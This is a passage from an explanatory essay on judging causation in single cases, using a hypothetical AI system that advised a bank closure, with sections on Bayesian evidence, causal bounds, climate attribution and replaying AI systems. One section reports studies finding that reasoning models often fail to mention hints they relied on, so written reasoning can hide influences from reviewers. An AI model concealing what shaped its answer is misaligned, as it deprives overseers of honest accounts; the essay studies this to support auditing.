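Likelihood ratios help here because, to calculate one, we have to estimate how likely the witness would be to say the same thing if the hypothesis were false. If the bank closure ends in disaster, the minister will want to blame the AI system whether or not it changed the decision. Suppose the probability of blaming it is 0.8 under $H_1$ and 0.6 under $H_2$. The ratio is 1.3, so the accusation barely supports $H_1$ over $H_2$. Now suppose the run ends, the minister becomes a national hero, and the minister says, "I would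 have left the banks open if the system hadn't told me to close them." Few politicians would say this unless it were true, because it gives away the credit. If the probability of saying it is 0.3 under $H_1$ and 0.03 under $H_2$, the ratio is 10.

### Missing documents

One clause of what Dulles said at the 1953 meeting stayed secret until December 1996, so anyone who studied the meeting before then was missing part of the evidence. Investigators of a recent decision will usually be missing much more of it.

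A missing document counts against a hypothesis only if we would expect to have found it. Suppose $H_1$ gives a 0.7 probability that somewhere in the archive there is a note of the minister changing course, and $H_2$ gives 0.1. If investigators read the whole archive and find no note, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1 - 0.7}{1 - 0.1} = \frac{0.3}{0.9} \approx 0.33$$

so the odds on $H_1$ fall by two thirds. If the government has released only half of the archive, and the note is equally likely to be in either half, the chances of finding it drop to 0.35 and 0.05. The ratio is then $0.65 / 0.95$, or about 0.68, and the odds fall by only a third.

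This assumes that the contents of the papers did not affect which half the government released. If officials held back the papers that embarrassed them, the released half may be misleading, and the investigator should ask who benefits from the omissions. The AI system's logs, if anyone kept them, may supply some of the missing information.

### Rivals that can both be true

So far, $H_1$ and $H_2$ could not both be true. Sherry Zaks, who studies research methods, argues in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* (2017) that such mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science. As Collier explains, she also describes coincident rivals, which work independently of each other, and congruent rivals, which produce the outcome together.

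The closure and the foreign loan could be coincident or congruent explanations. They are coincident if each calmed some depositors by itself. They are congruent if the lender agreed only because the banks were shut and depositors came back only because of the loan, in which case the run ended because of both. In either case, an investigator who treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive will wrongly count evidence that the loan helped as evidence against the closure.

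Defenders of the Bayesian approach reply that we can always rewrite overlapping explanations so that only one can be true. In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) do this for a murder with two suspects. Either suspect might have acted alone, or one might have lured the victim to the scene for the other to kill.

The bank case needs the same treatment, because $H_2$ covers two stories. In one, the minister had decided before reading the advice. In the other, the preemption case, the minister acted on the AI system's advice, but the governor was ready to give the same advice. The system's advice still counts as an actual cause in the preemption case. The next table splits $H_2$ equally between the two stories and keeps the overall numbers from the first calculation.

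| Story | Starting probability | Probability of the early draft | Probability of seven days | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on the advice, and would otherwise have left the banks open | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.294 |
| Acted on the advice, but the governor would have been enough | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.441 |
| Had already decided | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.265 |

The last column is each row's product divided by the sum of the three products. The probability that the closure depended on the advice is still about 0.29. But the advice was an actual cause in both of the first two stories, whose combined probability is about 0.74. The same evidence can therefore make it likely that the advice caused the closure but unlikely that it changed whether the banks closed, so an inquiry that asks only "Was it the AI?" could defend either answer.

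### Should investigators use numbers?

Political scientists disagree about whether to write down probabilities. In 2015, Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs proposed treating the strength of a test as a matter of degree instead of sorting evidence into four categories. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier welcomed the proposal and described his own version as an initial framing.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, propose replacing the four tests with explicit probabilities. To show that this is possible, they used Bayesian reasoning to reanalyze Fairfield's earlier study of taxing economic elites in unequal democracies. They treat a probability as a reasonable degree of belief given limited information, so they can assign one to something that can happen only once.

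Critics think this is impractical and gives a false sense of precision. Nobody has measured how often ministers borrow figures from AI systems, so 0.2 is a guess, though writing it as a decimal can make it look like a finding. A long list of documents also requires many guesses, and an investigator who wants a particular answer can adjust each one slightly to favor it.

Supporters answer that investigators make these judgements anyway. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports Humphreys's remark that Bayesian analysis only makes them more transparent and reliable. For example, a historian whose confidence in an explanation rises from 40% to 95% after reading one letter has treated the letter as more than 28 times as likely under that explanation as under its rival, a ratio few historians would defend if asked.

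The critics are right that nobody should report a 29% chance that the AI system made the difference. But the calculation is still useful, because it showed that the two investigators disagreed only about how often this ministry takes figures from outside advice. Without numbers, they might have argued about the minister's character instead. A sensible report would give the range of verdicts and identify the judgement they depend on.

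### Where the general knowledge comes from

Process tracing may look like a way round the sceptic's demand for comparable cases, since all the evidence comes from inside one case.

Mahoney explains that every test combines facts about the case with generalisations that the researcher already accepts. The early draft counts against $H_1$ only because ministries seldom draft closure orders they don't intend to use. If this ministry drafted one every weekend as a precaution, the draft would not count against $H_1$. He also warns that an error in one of these generalisations can invalidate the conclusion.

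But like Weber's empirical rules, these generalisations are about parts of the case, and the parts can have comparable cases. The ministry has issued hundreds of orders. To help settle their argument, the investigators could find, say, 60 past orders on which the minister had decided before any outside advice arrived, and count how many copied a figure from that advice. Twelve would support 0.2 and three would support 0.05. The count would be much better than a guess, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because officials might behave differently in a panic.

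On the evening of the 2000 presidential election, television networks announced that Al Gore had won Florida. Polls were still open for another twelve minutes in ten western counties, which are in a different time zone and strongly supported George W. Bush. The economist John Lott estimated that Bush lost between 7,500 and 37,500 votes because of the early announcements. Clarke, in *Process Tracing*, describes how the political scientist Henry Brady challenged this estimate by following the steps by which an announcement could lose Bush a vote. Brady began with about 379,000 voters in the ten counties.

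| Voters who | At most | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| had not yet voted but meant to | 4,200 | When Floridians voted in 1996 |
| also heard the announcement | 840 | How many people the media reach |
| also supported Bush | 560 | Support for Bush in the area |
| also stayed at home because of it | 56 | How voters respond to early announcements |

No other election had the same mistake in the same counties, but each step had comparable cases, because people have voted and watched television on other evenings. The comparison with Lott is imperfect because, as Clarke notes, Lott seems to have also counted the effect of an earlier mistaken report that all of Florida's polls had closed. Still, Lott's lowest figure is more than 130 times Brady's highest.

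Researchers also prefer short steps because the generalisations behind them are safer. A medical examiner can show that a knife cut a vein and that the cut was enough to kill, and few people would dispute either step. Mahoney similarly reasons that if a cause was necessary for an intermediate step, and that step was necessary for the outcome, then the cause was necessary for the outcome.

This inference needs care when something else could also have led to a closure. Even if officials wrote the closure order only because of the AI system's recommendation, without it they might have written another on the governor's word. The inference works only if no other route to a closure existed, and showing that requires evidence about the governor as well as the order. Even excellent evidence about the intermediate steps can therefore leave open whether the closure would have happened without the recommendation,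 and there are mathematical limits on how far such evidence can narrow the answer.

The sceptic can also reply that some steps are as unique as the whole case. Clarke argues that standard statistical methods cannot establish a link that has no similar cases, and that researchers have only begun to explain how process tracing could do so by other means. This isn't a serious problem for the minister's decision, because ministries leave plenty of written records and do similar things every week. It is more serious for the depositors, because we know something about how people behave in bank runs but very little about how they behave when every bank in the country has been shut for three days and the government announces a foreign loan. The sceptic may well be right that this step has no comparable cases, and we need to understand it to tell whether the closure or the loan ended the run.

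## How far evidence can settle a single case

Suppose the sceptic had a perfect trial, in which 200 countries suffer the same kind of bank run and a lottery decides which 100 of them close their banks. The run ends within a week in 30 of the countries that close their banks and in 12 of the countries that don't. If the finance minister of one of those 30 countries asks whether the closure was the reason, even this trial isn't enough to answer the question fully.

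### The probability of causation

The probability of causation is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the event, given that both happened. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call it the probability of necessity and define it as

$$PC = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true},\; Y = \text{true})$$

Here $X$ is the closure, $Y$ is the end of the run within a week, and $Y_{x'}$ is what would have happened to the run if the banks had stayed open. This probability expresses the but-for test, so it is 0 in a case of preemption, even though the closure was an actual cause.

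Let $p_1$ be the share of runs that end when governments close the banks, and $p_0$ the share that end when they don't. If chance alone decided who closed, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}\right) \le PC \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

In the invented trial, $p_1 = 0.30$ and $p_0 = 0.12$. The lower bound is $0.18/0.30 = 0.6$. The upper formula gives $0.88/0.30$, which is more than 1, so the upper bound is 1. The probability that the closure ended this minister's run is between 0.6 and 1.

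The trial can't narrow the range because quite different stories would produce the same results. The table shows two of them, per hundred countries.

| What a closure would do | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| End a run that would have continued | 18 | 30 |
| Nothing, because the run ends either way | 12 | 0 |
| Nothing, because the run continues either way | 70 | 58 |
| Prolong a run that would have ended | 0 | 12 |

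In both stories, 30 runs end if everyone closes the banks and 12 end if nobody does. But closing the banks caused 18 of the 30 successes in story A and all 30 in story B. Adding more countries wouldn't show which story is true, because each country either closes its banks or doesn't, so nobody ever sees which row it belongs to.

Oddly, the more harm closures do in other cases, the more likely it is that this one worked. If a closure can never prolong a run, an assumption called monotonicity, then story A holds and the probability that this closure worked is exactly 0.6. Michigan's closure in 1933 makes that assumption hard to accept.

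In the earlier aspirin trial, the recovery rates of 80% with aspirin and 50% without it put the probability that aspirin cured Ann's headache between 0.375 and 0.625, so the trial doesn't show whether aspirin was more likely than not the reason she recovered. If we required certainty about a single case before crediting a cause, we could hardly ever credit a medicine with curing someone.

There was no trial of the actual closure, and nobody knows either rate. If no run ended with the banks open, the probability of causation would be 1, and if every run did, it would be 0. The bounds are therefore 0 and 1, as the sceptic seems to have expected, but they describe only what can be learned from these two rates, and investigators have other evidence.

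### When people choose for themselves

Records of people who chose their own treatment can sometimes close the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the probability that a treatment caused an outcome. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and then died. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 died without it, so the lower bound is only 0.125. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who avoided it.

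The two sets of figures together prove that the drug killed Mr. A, even though it looks safe. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 people outside it would have died if none of them had taken the drug. The people who didn't take the drug account for all 28 of those deaths. Both of the users who died would therefore have lived without the drug, so the probability of causation is 1.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers. Applying the same reasoning to bank closures would require both a trial and a record of what governments chose, but only the record exists.

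*Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves exact bounds for causes and outcomes with any number of values, such as closures of zero, three or seven days. No formula can narrow these bounds using only a trial and a record of people's choices. A narrower answer requires further assumptions or a different kind of evidence.

### Evidence about the steps in between

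Process tracing offers a different kind of evidence, since it follows the steps between a cause and its outcome. *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2022) works out how much those steps, called mediators, can add, and describes its results as "largely negative."

In one example, a medicine raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. For a healthy child who took it, the probability of causation is at least 0.5. If researchers divide the path from medicine to health into any number of identical steps and find that every step went as expected for this child, the lower bound rises only to 0.58.

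With five steps, for instance, each step has at least a 0.89 probability of having been caused by the one before. That sounds strong, but the whole chain has to hold, and

$$0.89^5 \approx 0.56$$

A longer chain has more links that evidence could support, but also more that could have broken. With the rates from the bank trial, the same method raises the lower bound from 0.6 to 0.78.

Evidence about one well-chosen step between the closure and the outcome can be more informative. Suppose auditors can certify the banks as sound only while the banks are shut, and certification always ends a run. If the auditors certified the banks in this case, the closure made no difference only if the run would have ended by itself. Only 12% of runs do, so the probability of causation is 0.88. If the auditors never certified the banks, the closure changed nothing and the probability is 0. Among the 30 successful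 closures, the auditors would have certified the banks in about 20 and not in the other 10.

Dawid and colleagues prove that this is the best possible arrangement. However many steps investigators observe, the lower bound can't rise above $1 - p_0$. It could reach 1 only if the outcome never happened without the cause, and then the trial alone would be enough to show that the cause was responsible. If more than half of all runs end by themselves, no evidence about the steps can guarantee even a 50% probability that the closure was responsible. Such evidence can therefore prove that a cause made no difference, as a failed hoop test does, but not that it made one.

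The proof depends on these assumptions:

1. The cause, the outcome and every step between them either happen or don't.
2. Each step responds in the same way whether the step before it arose naturally or somebody brought it about.
3. Nothing outside the chain influences more than one part of it.
4. The steps form a single chain. Each depends only on the one before, and the cause has no other route to the outcome.
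5. Researchers know exactly how probable each step is, given the one before.

Dawid and colleagues chose these conditions because they are favourable, and real cases are usually less favourable. A closure might also calm depositors directly by giving them a week to think, and then the missing certificate would no longer show that the closure had no effect. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (2026) shows that when a cause also has a direct route to the outcome, knowing how the intermediate step generally works can lower the upper bound but does not change the lower bound.

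A smoking gun can fall outside the result if it isn't a step in the causal chain. For example, the minister's message saying they had planned to keep the banks open is testimony about what the minister would have done otherwise, which no trial can observe. The cabinet's instruction to close the banks only if the system advised it is similar, and it was given before the advice.

Statisticians call a background fact like that instruction a covariate. Dawid and colleagues show that a covariate can raise the probability of causation to 1. If ministers with such an instruction never close the banks without the system's advice, then $p_0 = 0$ for those ministers, and the lower bound on the probability of causation is 1. In practice ministers disobey instructions and lie in messages, so an investigator can get close to 1 but not reach it.

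This is little help with the end of the run, because few depositors leave evidence of this kind.

### One planet and one heatwave

Climate scientists also have a single case and no comparison group when they study whether greenhouse gas emissions caused a particular heatwave. They make the comparison with climate models, which use the physics of air, water and heat to simulate the weather with and without human influence.

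If $p_1$ is the probability of such a heatwave with the emissions and $p_0$ is the probability without them, the attributable fraction is

$$1 - \frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

This fraction is the same as the lower bound for the bank closure, written differently. In *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) explain that it equals the probability of causation if nothing influences both the emissions and the heatwave, and if the emissions never prevent a heatwave that would otherwise have happened. They consider both conditions reasonable for many kinds of event. If only the first holds, the fraction is a lower bound.

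Hannart and colleagues use the European heatwave of 2003 as an example. Taking illustrative values from the wide ranges in an earlier study, they suppose that such a summer would come once in 1,250 years without emissions and once in 125 years with them. The attributable fraction is then 0.9, so the heatwave very probably would not have happened without the emissions. But adding the emissions to a year without such a heatwave would produce one with a probability of only 0.0072. Hannart and colleagues think scientists are often too cautious when they say that emissions made such events more likely but did not cause this one.

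More recently, *Climate change increases heat health risks from 2026’s May and June heatwaves* reports model simulations in which warming from greenhouse gases made such heatwaves 3 to 7 times more likely and 1.4 to 1.8°C hotter. The attributable fraction is therefore between 0.67 and 0.86. Nights as hot as those during the heatwaves would have been essentially impossible without human-caused warming, so the fraction for them is close to 1.

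These figures are only as reliable as the models used to produce them. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) reports the most confidence in findings about extreme heat and cold, and the least in findings about events that have poor records or that global models simulate badly, such as thunderstorms and tornadoes.

### Should scientists hold the weather fixed?

Some climate scientists object that the attributable fraction describes a class of events, such as all summers above a certain temperature, rather than a single event, and ignores the particular weather that produced the event in question (*Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning*, 2026). *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem* (2024) traces another complaint to the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth in 2011. If the data are noisy and the models represent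 a rare weather pattern badly, researchers tend to conclude that humans had no influence, even though they may have failed to detect it.

The alternative is the storyline approach, which takes the weather pattern as given and estimates how much worse warming made the result. *2026/11/18-20 Florida Floods* (Faranda and Tabuke, 2026) took a related approach, comparing recent weather with similar patterns from 1950 to 1987. It found that weather like that behind the November floods now brings up to 4% more rain to north-eastern Florida. If the water rose only just above a flood barrier, even 4% more rain could have made the difference between a wet street and a flooded house.

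The storyline approach doesn't tell us whether warming made the weather pattern itself more or less common. Suppose a certain kind of flood happens only under one pattern. Warming makes the pattern half as common, but makes a flood 1.5 times as likely whenever the pattern occurs. Overall, such floods become

$$0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$$

times as likely as before. One team could truthfully report that warming made this flood worse, while another reported that warming had made such floods rarer. The storyline result seems closer to what people want to know about an event that has already happened, as long as nobody uses it to predict how many floods will follow.

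### What a model of a bank run would need

With a good model of depositors, we could in principle learn more about a single country than we could from even the perfect trial. We could simulate the same country twice, once with the banks closed and once with them open, and see which row of the earlier table it belongs to. But the result would apply to the simulated country, so we would need good reasons to think the real one worked in the same way.

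Climate modellers have such reasons because the physics doesn't change when people study it. Tian and Pearl point out that their bounds can be used to judge policies only if the hidden factors behind people's responses stay constant. This is plausible for a patient's genes over a few weeks, but they think it is less plausible in economies, where people face frequent shocks and react to one another. Depositors who have lived through one bank closure may rush to withdraw their money at the first rumour of another.

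The model would also have to pass tests on bank runs that its designers hadn't used to build it. Weather forecasters can check their models every day, but systemic banking crises are rare. Runs on single banks are more common and could test parts of the model.

Another difficulty is that a bank closure is part of the system being modelled. Modellers can remove greenhouse gases from a simulation and leave the rest alone, because a heatwave doesn't affect how much people emitted over the previous century. But the panic led to the closure, and the closure may have led to the loan. A model that keeps the banks open therefore also has to predict what the lender would have done, which is a political question.

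A more modest model, based on the storyline approach, would start from the actual deposits and withdrawals on the morning of the closure and simulate only the next seven days with the banks open. It wouldn't have to explain why the panic began, and investigators could check it against withdrawals at each branch in the days before. They would still have to guess how depositors would have reacted to news of the loan, so they should try several plausible guesses. If the chance that the run would have continued is at least 85% under every guess, the closure probably deserves credit, but if it ranges from 30% to 90%, the question remains open.

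## What re-running an AI system can and cannot show

Anyone who kept a copy of the AI system that recommended the closure can run the system itself again, whereas a simulation of the depositors depends on guesses about how they would have behaved.

Nobody can re-run the governor's decision this way. An investigator can ask a year later what the governor would have advised without a certain report, but by then the governor knows how the crisis ended. A stored model has no record of the ending, and each run starts with only the input it receives. In this respect the model is more like Holland's light switch than like depositors who remember the last panic.

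### A replay, step by step

Suppose the system's input included a memo from the governor arguing for closure, and an investigator wants to know whether the memo affected the recommendation. Re-running the system to test this takes five steps.

1. Load the same version of the model with the same settings.
2. Give it everything it received at the time, including its instructions, the documents and the results of any database queries or other tools it used.
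3. Set the random seed. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and the seed is the number that determines those random choices.
4. Run the system unchanged and check that it produces the original recommendation.
5. Remove the memo, run the system again and compare the results.

One run with the memo and one without it aren't enough, because a different seed might have led to different advice. The investigator therefore runs each version with 20 seeds. The system recommends closure in 19 of 20 runs with the memo and in 14 of 20 without it.

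So the memo seems to have pushed the system towards closure, but the system would probably have recommended closure anyway. If the true rates are 95% and 70%, the probability of causation, which here is the probability that the recommendation depended on the memo, is between $0.25/0.95$ and $0.30/0.95$, or about 26% to 32%. That range is much narrower than anyone could get for the closure and the run.

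Twenty runs may be too few to trust those rates, since a gap this large would appear about one time in eleven even if the memo had no effect. But the investigator can run the system as many more times as needed. The sceptic's third premise, that a unique decision has no comparable cases, is therefore false for the advice, even though nobody can repeat the bank run itself.

None of these runs includes the minister or the depositors. In the runs where the system advises against closure, we don't know whether the minister would have followed the system or the governor, or what the depositors would have done if the banks had stayed open. The investigator could ask another AI model to play the minister, but it might not behave like the real person.

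Removing the memo from the input is also different from imagining that the governor never wrote it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that changing only a system's input measures the effect of that input with the rest of the world held fixed. If the input also contains minutes of a meeting about the memo, the edited version will refer to a missing document, a combination that could never have occurred on the day.

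### When several inputs say the same thing

Removing the memo might not change the output, because a newspaper article in the input contains the same argument. This is another case of overdetermination, which can hide most of the influences on a computer system's output.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, studied recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. In one example, nine search methods each nominated up to 200 films for a user, and the system merged and ranked the nominations. *Mary Poppins* missed the top ten. Switching off one method that had not nominated the film did not change this. Switching off three others also left the film out, but switching off this method as well lifted the film to sixth place, because the method had been supporting the film's rivals. Since three other changes were needed before switching it off made a difference, the method's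 degree of responsibility for leaving the film out is 1/4.

Across 258,809 cases, switching off one component at a time found between 0.36% and 7.45% of the responsibility that the full search found. The gap is so large partly because the rule counts a component as responsible even if it matters only after, say, three others have been switched off, and many people would hesitate to go that far. Still, the investigator of the bank closure should try removing documents in groups as well as one by one. If removing both the memo and the article cuts the recommendations of closure from 19 to 4, the governor's argument mattered a great deal, even if removing either document alone changed nothing.

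Li and colleagues also recompute every later stage after each change. In the bank case, this means letting the system make new database queries if it reads different documents. The answers saved on the day may not cover those queries, so the investigator would need a copy of the database as it stood then. As Li and colleagues say of their method, the result doesn't establish intent or legal liability.

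### Audita

The adviser in the bank case is a single system, but developers now also build teams of AI agents that instruct each other. After an accident, each agent's developer has a reason to blame the others. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a way to divide the responsibility.

Each agent signs its messages with a secret cryptographic key, names the earlier messages it is acting on, and states what effect its command should have. The messages go into a record that nobody can alter without being detected. After an accident, Audita first checks whether each command's effect happened and contributed to the outcome. It discards, for example, an order to speed up that a supervisor cancelled in time. Audita then grades the remaining commands by the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and the degree of responsibility. Finally, it reruns the events without each supposed cause and reports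 only the causes whose removal makes the accident less likely. The verdict also records whether each agent breached a duty, so it can show that an agent broke a rule but made no difference to the outcome.

Du and Chen tested this on teams of language models solving school maths problems and on simulated factory accidents. The table shows each method's error in assigning responsibility, where zero is perfect.

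| Method | Maths teams | Simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita without the duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| An AI judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one command at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Averaging each agent's contribution over all possible groups | 0.223 | 0.452 |

In 300 simulated accidents that no agent had caused, Audita never named a culprit, while the AI judges named one every time, although their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". A government that simply asks a chatbot who was to blame for a bank closure will probably get a name, even if nobody was at fault.

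Audita's perfect score is limited evidence that its verdicts are correct, because Du and Chen used the same theory of responsibility to work out the correct answers. A method built on another theory was bound to score lower. They wrote separate code to compute the answers, which protects against programming errors but not against a mistaken theory. The verdicts also depend heavily on which duties somebody has written down. When Du and Chen changed the duties and left the causal facts alone, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

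Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- Investigators can re-execute the whole system exactly.
- Agents influence each other only through the recorded messages.
- Nobody has stolen a signing key.

The second would fail in most ministries, where the governor can telephone the minister. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita failed to attribute 0.157 of the responsibility, but didn't wrongly assign that share to anyone else.

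The third matters because people with something to lose may tamper with the record. Forged entries framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts when the record had no signatures, but the same forgeries had no effect when it had them.

### Exact and approximate replays

The first assumption can fail even with the same model and seed, because a server that handles several requests together may round its arithmetic differently and produce different words. Du and Chen therefore ran their exact replays one at a time on an otherwise idle machine.

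A ministry that uses a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's computers, usually can't arrange this. It can only compare how often the system recommends closure with and without the memo. If it makes $n$ runs of each kind, the Audita rule is to report a cause only when

$$\text{observed gap} \ge \delta + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest effect worth reporting and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of reporting a smaller one by mistake. With 20 runs of each kind and a 5% risk, the gap would have to be at least 0.66 even if $\delta$ is zero. The gap of 0.25 in our example falls far short, and the investigator would need 141 runs of each kind for it to pass. The rule is very cautious, but the runs are cheap.

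A replay can also look exact and be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a test environment for AI agents at 24 points, restored them, and compared what followed with the original run. A fixed script replaced the AI model, and one of the tools failed at random. The restored copies differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when it failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, all 24 matched.

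Neither comparing the copies with each other nor checking the final result would have revealed the problem, because the copies had always agreed and the result never changed. The test did not measure whether such errors change what a real model does, but an investigator should still compare the first replay with the original record in detail before changing anything.

### Finding the mistake by reading the log

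Replays take effort, so researchers often ask an AI model to read the log of a failed task and name the mistake. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, tests this on 184 logs from teams of AI agents. The model has to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. In the original results, cited by Du and Chen, the best methods found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

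Methods have since improved a lot. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to find the mistake. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the longer, hand-crafted logs and 67% of the shorter ones. Others have built specialised tools. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how errors spread, *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received, and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity. Finding the exact step is still difficult for all of these methods.

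| Method | Right step, shorter logs | Right step, longer logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |

A perfect score on the benchmark would not prove that a method finds causes, only that it agrees with the human annotators. The benchmark defines the decisive step by what would have happened if that step had been corrected, but *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the annotators only read the logs. They never corrected the step and ran the task again.

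A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this by inserting mistakes into the runs, so its makers know where each one is. Jin and colleagues' method, trained on part of the benchmark, found the right step 91.4% of the time. But inserted mistakes may be easier to spot. A decision that Guo and colleagues' tool flagged for misusing information was the decisive one 59.5% of the time on one set of inserted mistakes, but only 11.9% of the time on the original benchmark.

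Audita also loses its advantage on the Who&When logs, which can't be rerun. A version that only reads the logs found the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than the AI judges Du and Chen compared it with. If investigators of the bank closure have the log but can't rerun the system, they should treat any explanation of its advice as a hypothesis.

### The system's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the log may contain several pages of it. Even if those pages discuss falling deposits at length and never mention the governor's memo, the memo may still have influenced the answer.

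Researchers have tested such conclusions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model follows it and admits doing so. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study found that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. Another problem, described in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), is that a model may keep writing out reasoning long after it has settled on its answer.

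We can weigh the system's written reasoning as we would a witness's testimony. Suppose the system would mention the memo 20% of the time if the memo had influenced it and 5% of the time if it had not. A mention would then be fairly good evidence of influence, because its likelihood ratio of $0.20/0.05 = 4$ would raise a 50% belief that the memo had influenced the system to 80%. The absence of a mention would be almost worthless as evidence, because its ratio of $0.80/0.95$, or about 0.84, would lower the same 50% belief only to 46%.

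The 20% figure may be too pessimistic for advice on a bank run. Models seem to reveal more of their reasoning when they need to write to work something out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with hints that took some effort to decode. Unless told to conceal it, the models tended to write out how they used the hint, even when they could have decoded it silently. Weighing a memo against deposit figures and legal powers seems closer to decoding these hints than to copying an answer from one. But a model might also adopt the governor's view without any calculation, and then its reasoning might not show that influence.

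A more direct test is to resample a single step of the reasoning. Suppose the system wrote, "Waiting until Monday would be too dangerous." The investigator cuts the text just before this sentence, has the model continue 100 times, and separates the continuations that make the same point from those that don't. If the system recommends closure in 95% of the first group and 60% of the second, the sentence probably affected the recommendation. If it recommends closure equally often in both, the sentence may have had no effect, or it may have been one of several that were each enough to produce the recommendation. The investigator therefore has to test groups of sentences as well.

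A model's stated reasoning can affect a decision even if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. If the minister read the pages about falling deposits and found them convincing, those pages helped cause the closure, regardless of what produced the model's answer.

### What to store

None of this is possible unless somebody saved the right things at the time. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events, but an ordinary log of events is not enough for a replay. For a decision as important as a national bank closure, a ministry should store the following, besides the records that show whether the minister relied on the advice:

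- the model itself, or a binding promise from the provider to keep that exact version available
- the full input in its original order, including hidden instructions and anything the system remembered from earlier conversations
- every tool the system could use, the results it received, and a copy of any database it searched
- the settings, software versions, random seed and position in the sequence of random numbers
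- the complete output, with any written reasoning and any drafts
- the results of a few dozen unchanged runs made within days, to show how much the advice varied by chance

The messages take up little space. In the tests by Du and Chen, the record of a whole incident took up 118 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. The model is harder to preserve, because a company may be unwilling to hand over a copy of its most valuable product and may retire that version within a year or two. A replay on the model's successor would show only what the successor recommends.

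The ministry and the developer may both want to change the record if the closure goes badly, so it also matters who keeps it. Du and Chen suggest that several parties sign a digital fingerprint of the record, which lets any of them detect a later change without making confidential contents public. In the bank case, the ministry, the developer and the national auditor could each hold a copy of the fingerprint.

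Even a complete record sometimes won't isolate the cause. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for learning from the failures of customer-service agents. The system reruns failed cases, varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If the reruns don't show which was at fault, it labels the cause as unknown or lists several causes. An inquiry into the closure should be just as willing to report an unknown cause or several possible ones.

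## What one outcome says about the quality of the advice

Re-running the AI system can show why it recommended closing the banks, but not whether the advice was good. The bank run did end, but the outcome alone doesn't settle that question, because a choice can be good on the information available at the time and still turn out badly.

### Good bets that lose

In a case from Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. The gamble is worth 0.8 × $300 = $240 on average, so it is a good bet unless he badly needs the money. It remains a good bet even if he wins nothing, which will happen one time in five.

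If the chance of winning were only 20%, the gamble would be worth $60, and giving up $200 for it would be a bad bet, even though he would still win $300 one time in five. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) also objects to grading AI models' decisions by their results, because the result usually depends on things outside the decision maker's control.

Baron and Hershey accept that results can be useful evidence in two ways. If we don't know what an adviser knew, a disaster gives us some reason to suspect that the adviser ignored a warning. We can also learn about the odds in similar decisions from a result. You learn something by drawing a red card from a deck of unknown make-up, but nothing if you already know the deck is ordinary. An AI system's advice on bank runs is more like the unknown deck, because nobody knows how often it works.

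### How much a success is worth

Imagine that a good adviser's recommendations succeed 80% of the time and a poor adviser's 50% of the time. A ministry thinks its AI system is equally likely to be either. After one success, Bayes' rule puts the probability that it is a good adviser at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

The ministry learns a little from one success, and even less when the outcome to avoid is a rare disaster. The second row of the table uses assumed disaster rates of 1% for a good adviser's recommendations and 5% for a poor one's.

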